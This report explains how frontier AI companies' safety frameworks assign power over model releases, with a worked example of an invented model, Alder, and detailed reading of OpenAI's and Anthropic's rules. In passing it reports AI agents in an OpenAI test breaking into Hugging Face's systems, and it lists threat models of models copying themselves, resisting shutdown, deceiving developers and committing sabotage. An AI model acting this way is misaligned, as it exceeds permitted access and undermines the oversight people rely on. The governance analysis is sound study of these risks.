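# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the power of internal risk officers over model releases

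## What a frontier safety framework is and who decides on a release

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Severe here means harm on the scale of a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies describe which dangerous abilities they test for, what protections those abilities require and, less clearly, who inside the company decides what happens next.

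The release decision is the final choice of whether to deploy a model, delay it, limit access to it or withhold it. Some companies have created posts for people who assess the risks beforehand, such as OpenAI's Head of Preparedness and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. A framework may promise safeguards without making clear whether the holder of such a post can hold back a model that the rest of the company wants to sell.

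### From threat model to release decision

Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise. The news outlet Transformer quotes the version given by Holden Karnofsky, one of the early proponents: if an AI model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls X a tripwire capability. Part of the appeal was that strong safeguards are difficult and expensive, and a company has to pay for them only once a model is dangerous enough to need them.

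There are six steps between the "if" and the release. An imaginary model, Alder, serves as an example for all six. Its maker has just finished training it and wants to launch it on 3 March. Every number about Alder below is invented.

The company starts with a threat model, a plausible pathway from the AI model to catastrophic harm. In Alder's threat model, a malicious person with an undergraduate biology degree uses the AI model to learn how to obtain, grow and spread a known pathogen. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and tracks these policies, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as the most common threat models across the industry in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some companies also consider models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people at scale or deceive their developers. A company can miss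 a danger at this stage by not thinking of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks and gave most companies close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability that requires specified safeguards once a model reaches it. Alder's maker, for example, sets a threshold where a model "gives a novice significant help in making a known biological weapon." OpenAI and Anthropic have both used roughly similar thresholds. The threshold concerns what the model could do for a determined user, so a model can reach it even if it usually declines such requests.

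For the same reason, the evaluation has to draw out everything the model can do. Alder's testers use a version without refusals and give two groups of twenty volunteers a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work. Nine people with Alder complete the task, against three with only the internet. Researchers call this an uplift trial. According to METR, Anthropic ran such trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. The trial does not settle whether Alder has crossed the threshold, because the threshold uses the word "significant" rather than a number. Somebody has to decide whether nine against three is enough, so three steps before the release decision, the outcome already depends on that person's judgement and on how much they want a particular answer.

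If the company accepts that Alder is over the risk threshold, the framework calls for safeguards: training the model to refuse, filters that read questions and answers, monitoring of accounts, and protection of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The other safeguards depend on protecting the weights because anyone who has them may be able to undo the refusal training, as the Carnegie Endowment paper explains. Stelling and colleagues use two measurements to link danger to safeguards. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and a company that cannot meet this requirement should pause development or deployment until it can. Alder's maker has set the control threshold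 at blocking 99% of a standard set of attacks.

By late February the filter blocks 97%. Alder must now judge whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after it has applied its safeguards, is small enough to accept. One manager points out that a rival's model already gives novices about as much help, so Alder's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, is slight. Several real companies measure risk against competitors in this way, and Stelling and colleagues warn that the practice could lower standards across the industry. They also found that no company scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies usually use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Anthropic admits in its share prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's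 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Alder's maker must therefore decide on the release with evidence that is two percentage points short. It could launch on 3 March anyway, wait three weeks for a better filter, sell only to customers it has vetted, or shelve the model. A strict reading of its framework rules out the first option. Real frameworks are often looser than Alder's. Nine of the twelve that METR examined include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedge such steps with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave more to the judgment of the people making the decision.

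### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September, promising to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, says this promise is missing from the February 2026 version. OpenAI published its first version within months of Anthropic's. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, records that Britain's AI Safety Institute asked developers about their policies for "responsible capability scaling" before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

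The practice spread with the second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates from the summit's opening day. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each agreed to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, lists these terms along with a promise to develop internal accountability and governance and give them enough resources, which leaves each company to decide who holds authority.

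Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to the index, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. The Seoul promises were voluntary, though California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to frameworks.

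### Owner, adviser, executive, board, auditor

At Alder's maker, five people or bodies have some part in what happens on 3 March. They are easy to confuse because all of them work on the model's safety.

The risk owner manages the risk. In this example, that is the engineer in charge of the filter, who is accountable for the missing two percentage points. The adviser assesses the risk and reports that assessment to the others, including whether the engineer's figures are credible. The adviser may be a risk officer, whose main job is to assess and challenge risk across the company, or a committee. The executive, usually the chief executive or a deputy, decides on the release and can go against the advice.

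The board of directors oversees the executive and checks whether management is keeping risk within the agreed limits. It can replace a chief executive who fails to do this, but it would not normally choose a launch date. The auditor checks whether everyone followed the procedure, including whether the testers used a version of the model that does not refuse requests and whether the adviser saw the results before the decision. An auditor might find no breach of procedure and still think the launch a mistake, because judging the launch is not the auditor's job.

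One person can hold more than one of these roles. An engineer who writes the assessment of a filter he built is judging his own work. Executives can also sit on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, names Dario Amodei as both chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei as both president and chair of the board. Such overlaps are common in companies, but they mean that a decision referred to the board may be reviewed partly by the people who made it.

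This is why a job title does not show which role someone has. A "head of preparedness" could own the safeguards, advise on them or make the decision, and the powers attached to the title could change from one year to the next. The most important power is a veto, which allows its holder to stop a release and which the chief executive cannot override alone. Stelling and colleagues found that, for most of the twelve companies, it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Even a formal power to approve may cover only part of the process. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models, according to the passages that METR reproduces, but on releases it makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the power to approve with the chief executive.

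To judge how much power an officer has over a release, one has to know whose signature a launch needs and what happens if the officer refuses to sign. It also helps to know who can dismiss her and whether she sees the test results before the company announces a date. Two advisers can have the same title even if one learns of a problem the day before a launch, from a team whose head also sets her pay, and the other learns of it six weeks earlier and reports to the board.

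### What a delay costs

Alder's three-week delay would be a significant disadvantage, first of all because competitors are close. In November 2026, Dario Amodei called even six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, published by Yeni Şafak, cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow it relative to competitors without similar constraints.

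New models also bring in most of the money. Yeni Şafak reports from Anthropic's prospectus that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the quarter before its filing came from models less than six months old. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in part of a single quarter, helped by the July launch of GPT-5.6, according to Financial Times reporting quoted in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). Meanwhile, the price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to the research firm Morningstar. A company that delays a finished model by a few months may therefore sell it for less.

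Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its cash. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it was in no immediate danger. But AI companies keep returning to investors for money because their revenue is not keeping pace with spending on this scale, as Primack (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for its IPO*. OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to list their shares "before capital runs out", the analyst Gil Luria said in Business Standard's *Anthropic confidentially files for US IPO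 as it looks to beat OpenAI*. A strong new model would help either company in that race.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI plans to wait until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak. Analysts now follow Anthropic, and they could judge it slow if OpenAI releases a stronger model first, even if Anthropic thinks its caution is right, as Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* anticipated. Outside shareholders cannot vote to end that caution, because the co-founders control 50.1% of the general vote and a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' money against the interests of others. But shareholders can sell, and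 a lower share price would make the next fundraising more expensive and reduce the value of employees' holdings, probably including those of the employees whose job is to recommend a delay.

Amodei answered on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as it needed and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later he announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and Constantin reports that some launches slipped. These steps cost money, which makes his pledge more credible. They do not show that a risk officer has power, because the chief executive may have wanted them himself.

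### The test of influence

The test, then, is whether an internal officer changed a decision the business would otherwise have made, which is narrower than whether the company was careful.

Alder would clearly pass if the company planned to launch on 3 March, the officer objected to the 97%, and the model came out on 24 March with a better filter. Launching on time but only to vetted customers would also count, since the officer would have changed the terms of the release. A delay because the data centre was not ready would not count, even if the extra weeks helped safety. A delay that the chief executive had settled on before the officer spoke would not count either. If the officer objected and the model went out unchanged on 3 March, that would be evidence against her influence, at least in that case.

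A launch that goes ahead on time with her approval is hard to interpret. She may have approved it because Alder was safe enough, or because she had learned that objecting was useless. Or the engineers may have built a stronger filter back in January because they knew she would refuse a weak one, in which case she had a good deal of influence that left no trace. The test misses this kind of influence, and outsiders will also miss some open disagreements because they mostly see what a company chooses to publish. The most informative evidence comes from cases where the original plan, the objection and the outcome are all on record.

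## OpenAI's written rules: an advisory group without a veto

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision on whether to release a model. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's risk experts do much of the work that leads up to that decision but cannot block it. This version, dated 15 April 2025, is the second, after a beta in December 2023. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework again, but it does not appear to have published the result by early December.

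### Severe harm and the two thresholds

OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's other safety work covers lesser harms. OpenAI chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

The framework currently has three Tracked Categories of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, OpenAI must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe in the sense above. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in that form with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

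Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without a human |
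| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyber operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

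The cybersecurity thresholds became the most important in 2026. Under OpenAI's definition, a model could reach High by carrying out a whole attack on a fairly well-defended target automatically, or by finding software flaws that would be useful in real attacks and exploiting them without a person's help.

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with access to tools but no human help, it can find zero-day flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity. The second is that, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

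None of these criteria has a numerical cutoff. Testers can report that a model broke out of a well-defended browser and took over an operating system, but someone still has to decide whether two such systems count as "many" and whether the method was "novel".

A model at High in biology needs strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model at High in cybersecurity needs both, plus safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which OpenAI must have in place before large-scale use inside the company. A model at High in self-improvement needs only the security controls.

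In each of the three categories, reaching the Critical level requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the firmest rule in the framework. But OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending the halt, and version 2 gives examples of safeguards only up to the High level.

### From test results to a launch

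If Alder, the invented model with the leaky filter, belonged to OpenAI, the framework would apply, because it covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers major new agents that only employees use, and significant changes to existing models, such as releasing the weights. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, makes the final decision on whether a model is covered. The SAG also approves the threat models. These are its clearest decision-making powers, and it uses both well before a launch.

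Testing starts with automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. For each test, the company sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

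The scores go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that Alder has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. It is supposed to weigh all the evidence, so a high score alone does not decide the finding. OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about how final that finding is. OpenAI writes in one place that the SAG determines that a model has crossed a threshold, but elsewhere refers to the group's "recommendation on capability levels".

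If the SAG finds Alder to be High, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways this launch could lead to severe harm and match each one to safeguards. They present evidence of how well the safeguards work, estimate the residual risk and disclose any gaps in the information. OpenAI's procedure includes choosing a measure and a target for each safeguard, so the 99% target for Alder's filter and the 97% it achieves would both belong in the report.

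The SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It recommends deployment if it is confident that they do, can ask for more evaluation if it is unsure, and recommends stronger safeguards or different conditions of release if it finds them too weak. OpenAI does not list withholding the model among these recommendations, although demanding a safeguard that nobody can yet build would have the same effect. OpenAI also asks the SAG to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. For Alder, the group might propose three more weeks of work on the filter, or a launch to vetted customers only.

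The recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject it. Leadership could therefore reject the proposed three-week delay and launch on 3 March.

### Appendix B: who can overrule whom

The appendix on decision-making defines leadership as "the CEO or a person designated by them". Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy and whether to accept the residual risk that the SAG has estimated.

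This fits awkwardly with the framework's main promise that OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If the SAG concludes that they do not and the chief executive launches anyway, the company has arguably broken its own rules, because it makes the SAG responsible for that assessment. The company could answer that leadership may reject the group's recommendations and had reached a different view of the same evidence. The text supports both readings, and the chief executive would choose between them.

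Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. OpenAI says this balances continuity with fresh perspectives. A member who opposes a launch may therefore need the same executive's approval within a year to stay on. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so the chair could recommend releasing Alder on the group's behalf even if most members wanted to hold it back. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate, with leadership choosing each new one.

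Under the appendix, the SAG also cannot delay a decision by making others wait for its advice, as advisers without a veto sometimes can. Leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster", a US Senate term for blocking a vote by talking without end.

OpenAI does not explain the filibuster clause, but there is a reasonable case for it. A chief executive may need to act within hours, and the quick decision might well be to pull a model from the market. If nothing could happen until a committee had finished, an advisory body would also gain a veto that nobody had decided to give it. But OpenAI did not limit the clause to emergencies or cautious decisions, so it also covers a launch made urgent by a rival's announcement. The framework has a separate fast-track procedure for the SAG to handle reports of rapidly developing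 risks, so the clause is not the only way to deal with an emergency.

Only the board stands above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee sees how the process works, can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. Where necessary, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*, an Italian news article about a new member of the committee, describes the committee as the last filter, with the power to approve or refuse a release. The framework gives the committee less power than that, since the board holds the power to reverse decisions and leadership can launch without waiting for the committee. If the committee can refuse a release in advance, that power must come from another document.

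The SAG also has no stated right to take a disagreement to the committee. The directors can ask whether the group objected, but the appendix does not require anyone to tell them if they don't ask. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, but overruling the SAG is not in itself a breach.

Outsiders would have trouble finding out that OpenAI had launched a model against the SAG's advice. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for deploying, but not the SAG's recommendation. Such a launch could therefore be widely known within the company while the published documents included the reasons for going ahead but not the SAG's objections.

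### What changed between 2023 and 2025

According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, the first version of the framework limited a model's development and deployment based on its risk level. OpenAI would add safeguards to a model and then repeat the capability tests. A model that still scored too high could not be released.

Version 2 has no such ceiling. OpenAI can release a High model if the safeguards are good enough, and it notes that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. It also dropped the levels "low" and "medium" because, it said, they had played no part in its actual work. It now calls the old practice of re-testing the safeguarded model "flawed". The criticism has some merit, because a model that declines test questions may look harmless even though a determined attacker needs only one phrasing that works.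 Testing each safeguard separately, with people trying to break it, should give better evidence.

The ceiling had a different advantage, because a risk officer could cite it. "The score is too high" is harder for an executive to argue with than "I do not think we have sufficiently minimized the risk". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post that accompanied version 2, OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. Version 2 requires more evidence, mainly through the Safeguards Reports, but it does not set a limit on how much risk may remain. The decision is therefore better informed but depends more on judgement.

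OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) presented this as a decision that mass manipulation was no longer a critical risk. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions across society. It still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations.

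The reply is consistent, but OpenAI introduced the five criteria in the same version that used them to exclude persuasion. A campaign that changes the result of an election might do enormous damage without killing anyone or causing measurable financial loss. Persuasive ability also no longer leads to a threshold finding or a Safeguards Report, so the SAG has no set occasion to object to a model's release on that ground.

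OpenAI moved other risks to a new list of Research Categories, which it studies but does not tie to High and Critical thresholds. It put nuclear and radiological weapons there because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and it cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also cited physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material.

OpenAI split the old category of model autonomy into parts. Self-improvement stayed on the main list. A model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown became a research topic, as did its ability to carry out long plans without human direction, because OpenAI considered the threat models too immature. OpenAI's example of long plans was a cyberattack that no human directs. In the summer of 2026, agents running an OpenAI test came close to that example when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.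 The framework already covered the ability in part, since it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High in a Tracked Category.

The marginal-risk clause drew a more general worry. It applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

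- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that its own precautions achieve less once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. If anyone can get help with a pathogen from a rival's unprotected model, a three-week delay to Alder may protect nobody. The company says the third condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

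Stelling and colleagues' warning that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry still applies, because the third condition limits the decline but does not prevent it. If a rival's filter blocks 80% of attacks, OpenAI could reduce its own requirement from 99% to 85% and still be more careful than the rival. A third company with the same clause could not go below 85% if it measured itself against OpenAI, but it could settle at 81% if it measured itself against the rival. The least careful company would then set the minimum for everyone else. OpenAI also makes the assessment required by the first condition itself. The duty to announce the change is probably the strongest protection, because a company might not want to explain it.

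Rivals' models can also affect a decision without any announcement. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, and the three conditions do not apply here. The manager argued that a rival already helps novices as much as Alder does. He could not use this to deny that Alder is High, because OpenAI measures the help against the tools of 2021, but he could use it a few days later to argue that a filter at 97% was good enough.

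The 2023 version established a dedicated preparedness team alongside the SAG, according to AGORA. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) still described the team as the group that identified, forecast and quantified frontier capabilities and potential catastrophic risks. Version 2, published two months later, does not mention a preparedness team. It assigns tasks to the SAG, to leadership and to the "safety organization leader", and otherwise refers to "our team" or "we". The omission did not abolish the team, but it left the team without any formal rights in the published rules, so OpenAI could reorganise it without amending them. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

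### What the Head of Preparedness decides

Version 2 does not mention the post of Head of Preparedness either. OpenAI described the duties in a job listing published in December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that the holder leads the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, anticipates harms from OpenAI's models and guides how the company reduces them.

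Under the framework, the Head leads the work that comes before a decision, including the threat models, the evaluations and the design of safeguards. The SAG checks part of this work by approving the threat models. It then relies on the technical work to judge whether a model is dangerous and whether the safeguards are enough. The chief executive makes the release decision, and the framework does not require the Head's signature on a launch.

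The Head could gain more authority by appointment. The chief executive may designate anyone, including the Head, to make the final decisions, and leadership could name the Head as a member or chair of the SAG. But the chief executive would grant these powers and could revoke them, so they would not amount to a veto.

The Head may still have considerable influence, mostly early in the process, by choosing the tests and proposing what counts as a worrying score. Those choices shape everything the SAG later reads. If the Head had persuaded everyone in January that Alder's filter must block 99% of attacks, an executive who wanted to launch in March would have to explain why missing that target was acceptable. If the target had been 95%, the filter would have met it. But this influence depends on colleagues accepting the target and on leadership funding the work, since Appendix B also makes leadership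 responsible for resources.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document for legal requirements and still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Less than three months later, it had decided that the framework needed to change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the decision to the breach of Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

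Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety framework, which mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It gave no date and did not mention who would decide on releases.

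The old thresholds stayed in use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) repeated both of version 2's conditions for Critical and designated Astra as the first model to reach that level. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not promised to, and it does not appear to have done so.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. The company was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Such a requirement would move one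 checkpoint from the launch to the training run, when a company has spent less money and has probably not yet promised customers a date.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is the closest thing to a newer account of decision rights. It states that the company's determinations may be reviewed with the SAG and that the board's committee oversees them. Under version 2, the SAG reviews every deployment the framework covers, so "may" would weaken the group if OpenAI meant it as a rule, but it could equally be loose wording in a summary. Without a published version 3, Appendix B remains the best evidence of who decides.

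In August 2026, OpenAI introduced one new power to stop work, which applies to research. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, whereas for a launch the SAG has to persuade the chief executive to wait.

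## Anthropic's written rules: an officer who approves alongside the chief executive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a written power that OpenAI's Head of Preparedness lacks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the RSO together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for development and deployment. Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was apparently still the latest version in early December.

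### Four thresholds and two sets of safeguards

The policy is voluntary and covers catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For each of the policy's four thresholds, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself.

| Threshold | A model reaches it when | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones, including filters, vetted access and constant testing for ways around them |
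| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses, and propose policies for early detection to governments |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and the company's monitoring |
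| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research and publish the findings |

Alongside these plans, Anthropic lists more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer whose model can help create novel weapons should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following them.

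Alder, the invented model whose filter blocks 97% of attacks, short of its 99% target, would be over the first threshold. Anthropic's plan for that threshold applies whatever its rivals do. Under it, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which are AI models that screen questions and answers. Launching Alder with a weaker filter than those would break the plan. If the filter were at least as robust, Alder could miss the 99% target and still comply, and the chief executive and the RSO would use their judgement to decide whether to launch it.

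### The officer's six duties

Anthropic promises to maintain the post of RSO and describes its holder as "a designated member of staff" who is responsible for implementing the policy. The RSO has six listed duties:

1. To propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. To approve "relevant" decisions on developing or deploying models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. To review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
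4. To oversee how the company implements the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources.
5. To receive and address reports of possible breaches.
6. To make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

The second duty gives the RSO a say in releases, though Anthropic does not define which decisions are relevant. The contract reviews could also matter, because they let the RSO see a promise to a customer or partner before that promise makes delaying a release expensive. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness has no comparable role.

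The combination also has a weakness, because the RSO approves decisions under rules that she helps to write, interprets and puts into practice. In the terms used for Alder's maker, she is partly a risk owner, partly an adviser and partly an executive. If she has failed to get enough staff for the team that builds the filter, she is judging the results of her own failure when she decides whether 97% is enough.

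### A Risk Report from draft to approval

The main document the RSO approves is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some that only employees use. For each threat, Anthropic assesses the residual risk and discusses whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, makes its case on misaligned models in eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also includes Claude's review of that assessment.

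Anthropic's subject experts make the assessment and write the draft. The company then asks for internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) required "separate internal reviewers" to give this feedback. Version 3.4 requires "comprehensive internal feedback" but doesn't say it must come from separate people. A colleague who helped with the draft could now provide it, although Anthropic may still use independent reviewers.

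The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the RSO for approval. After approving the report, they promptly share it, their decision and the internal feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing the board. If an expert thought the evidence on Alder was too weak, the directors would therefore receive her written objection. OpenAI has no such rule for objections from its Safety Advisory Group.

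But the directors may read the objection after the launch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the chief executive and the RSO to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". Anthropic now requires notice only after the report is approved, and does not say that a launch must wait for that notice.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each new model. Suppose it had published one in December and planned the next for May, with Alder due to launch on 3 March. If Alder was significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic had already analysed, the company would have to publish an analysis when it deployed the model. But Anthropic requires the four-step procedure of drafting, feedback, approval and notice for Risk Reports, not for these single-model analyses, so the RSO's say over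 Alder would rest on her general duty to approve relevant deployments. The executive could even argue that the RSO had approved Alder in December, before anyone had measured the filter, as one of the "downstream" plans that came with the report.

### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

Suppose the chief executive wants to launch Alder on 3 March and the RSO refuses. The launch probably can't go ahead, because Anthropic gives the decision to both of them and provides no way for one to overrule the other. Another clause also suggests that both must normally approve, since it requires the board and the Trust to approve a report in certain cases, "rather than just the CEO and RSO".

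The RSO also makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy, so she could rule that it requires her consent. A chief executive could reply that this duty does not let her decide the limits of her own power. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to resolve unintended ambiguities by following "the Responsible Scaling Officer or CEO's judgment", which would not help if the two disagreed. Neither version provides for a deadlock to go to the board. The rule on notifying the board applies only after an approval, so it does not cover a report that the RSO has refused to sign.

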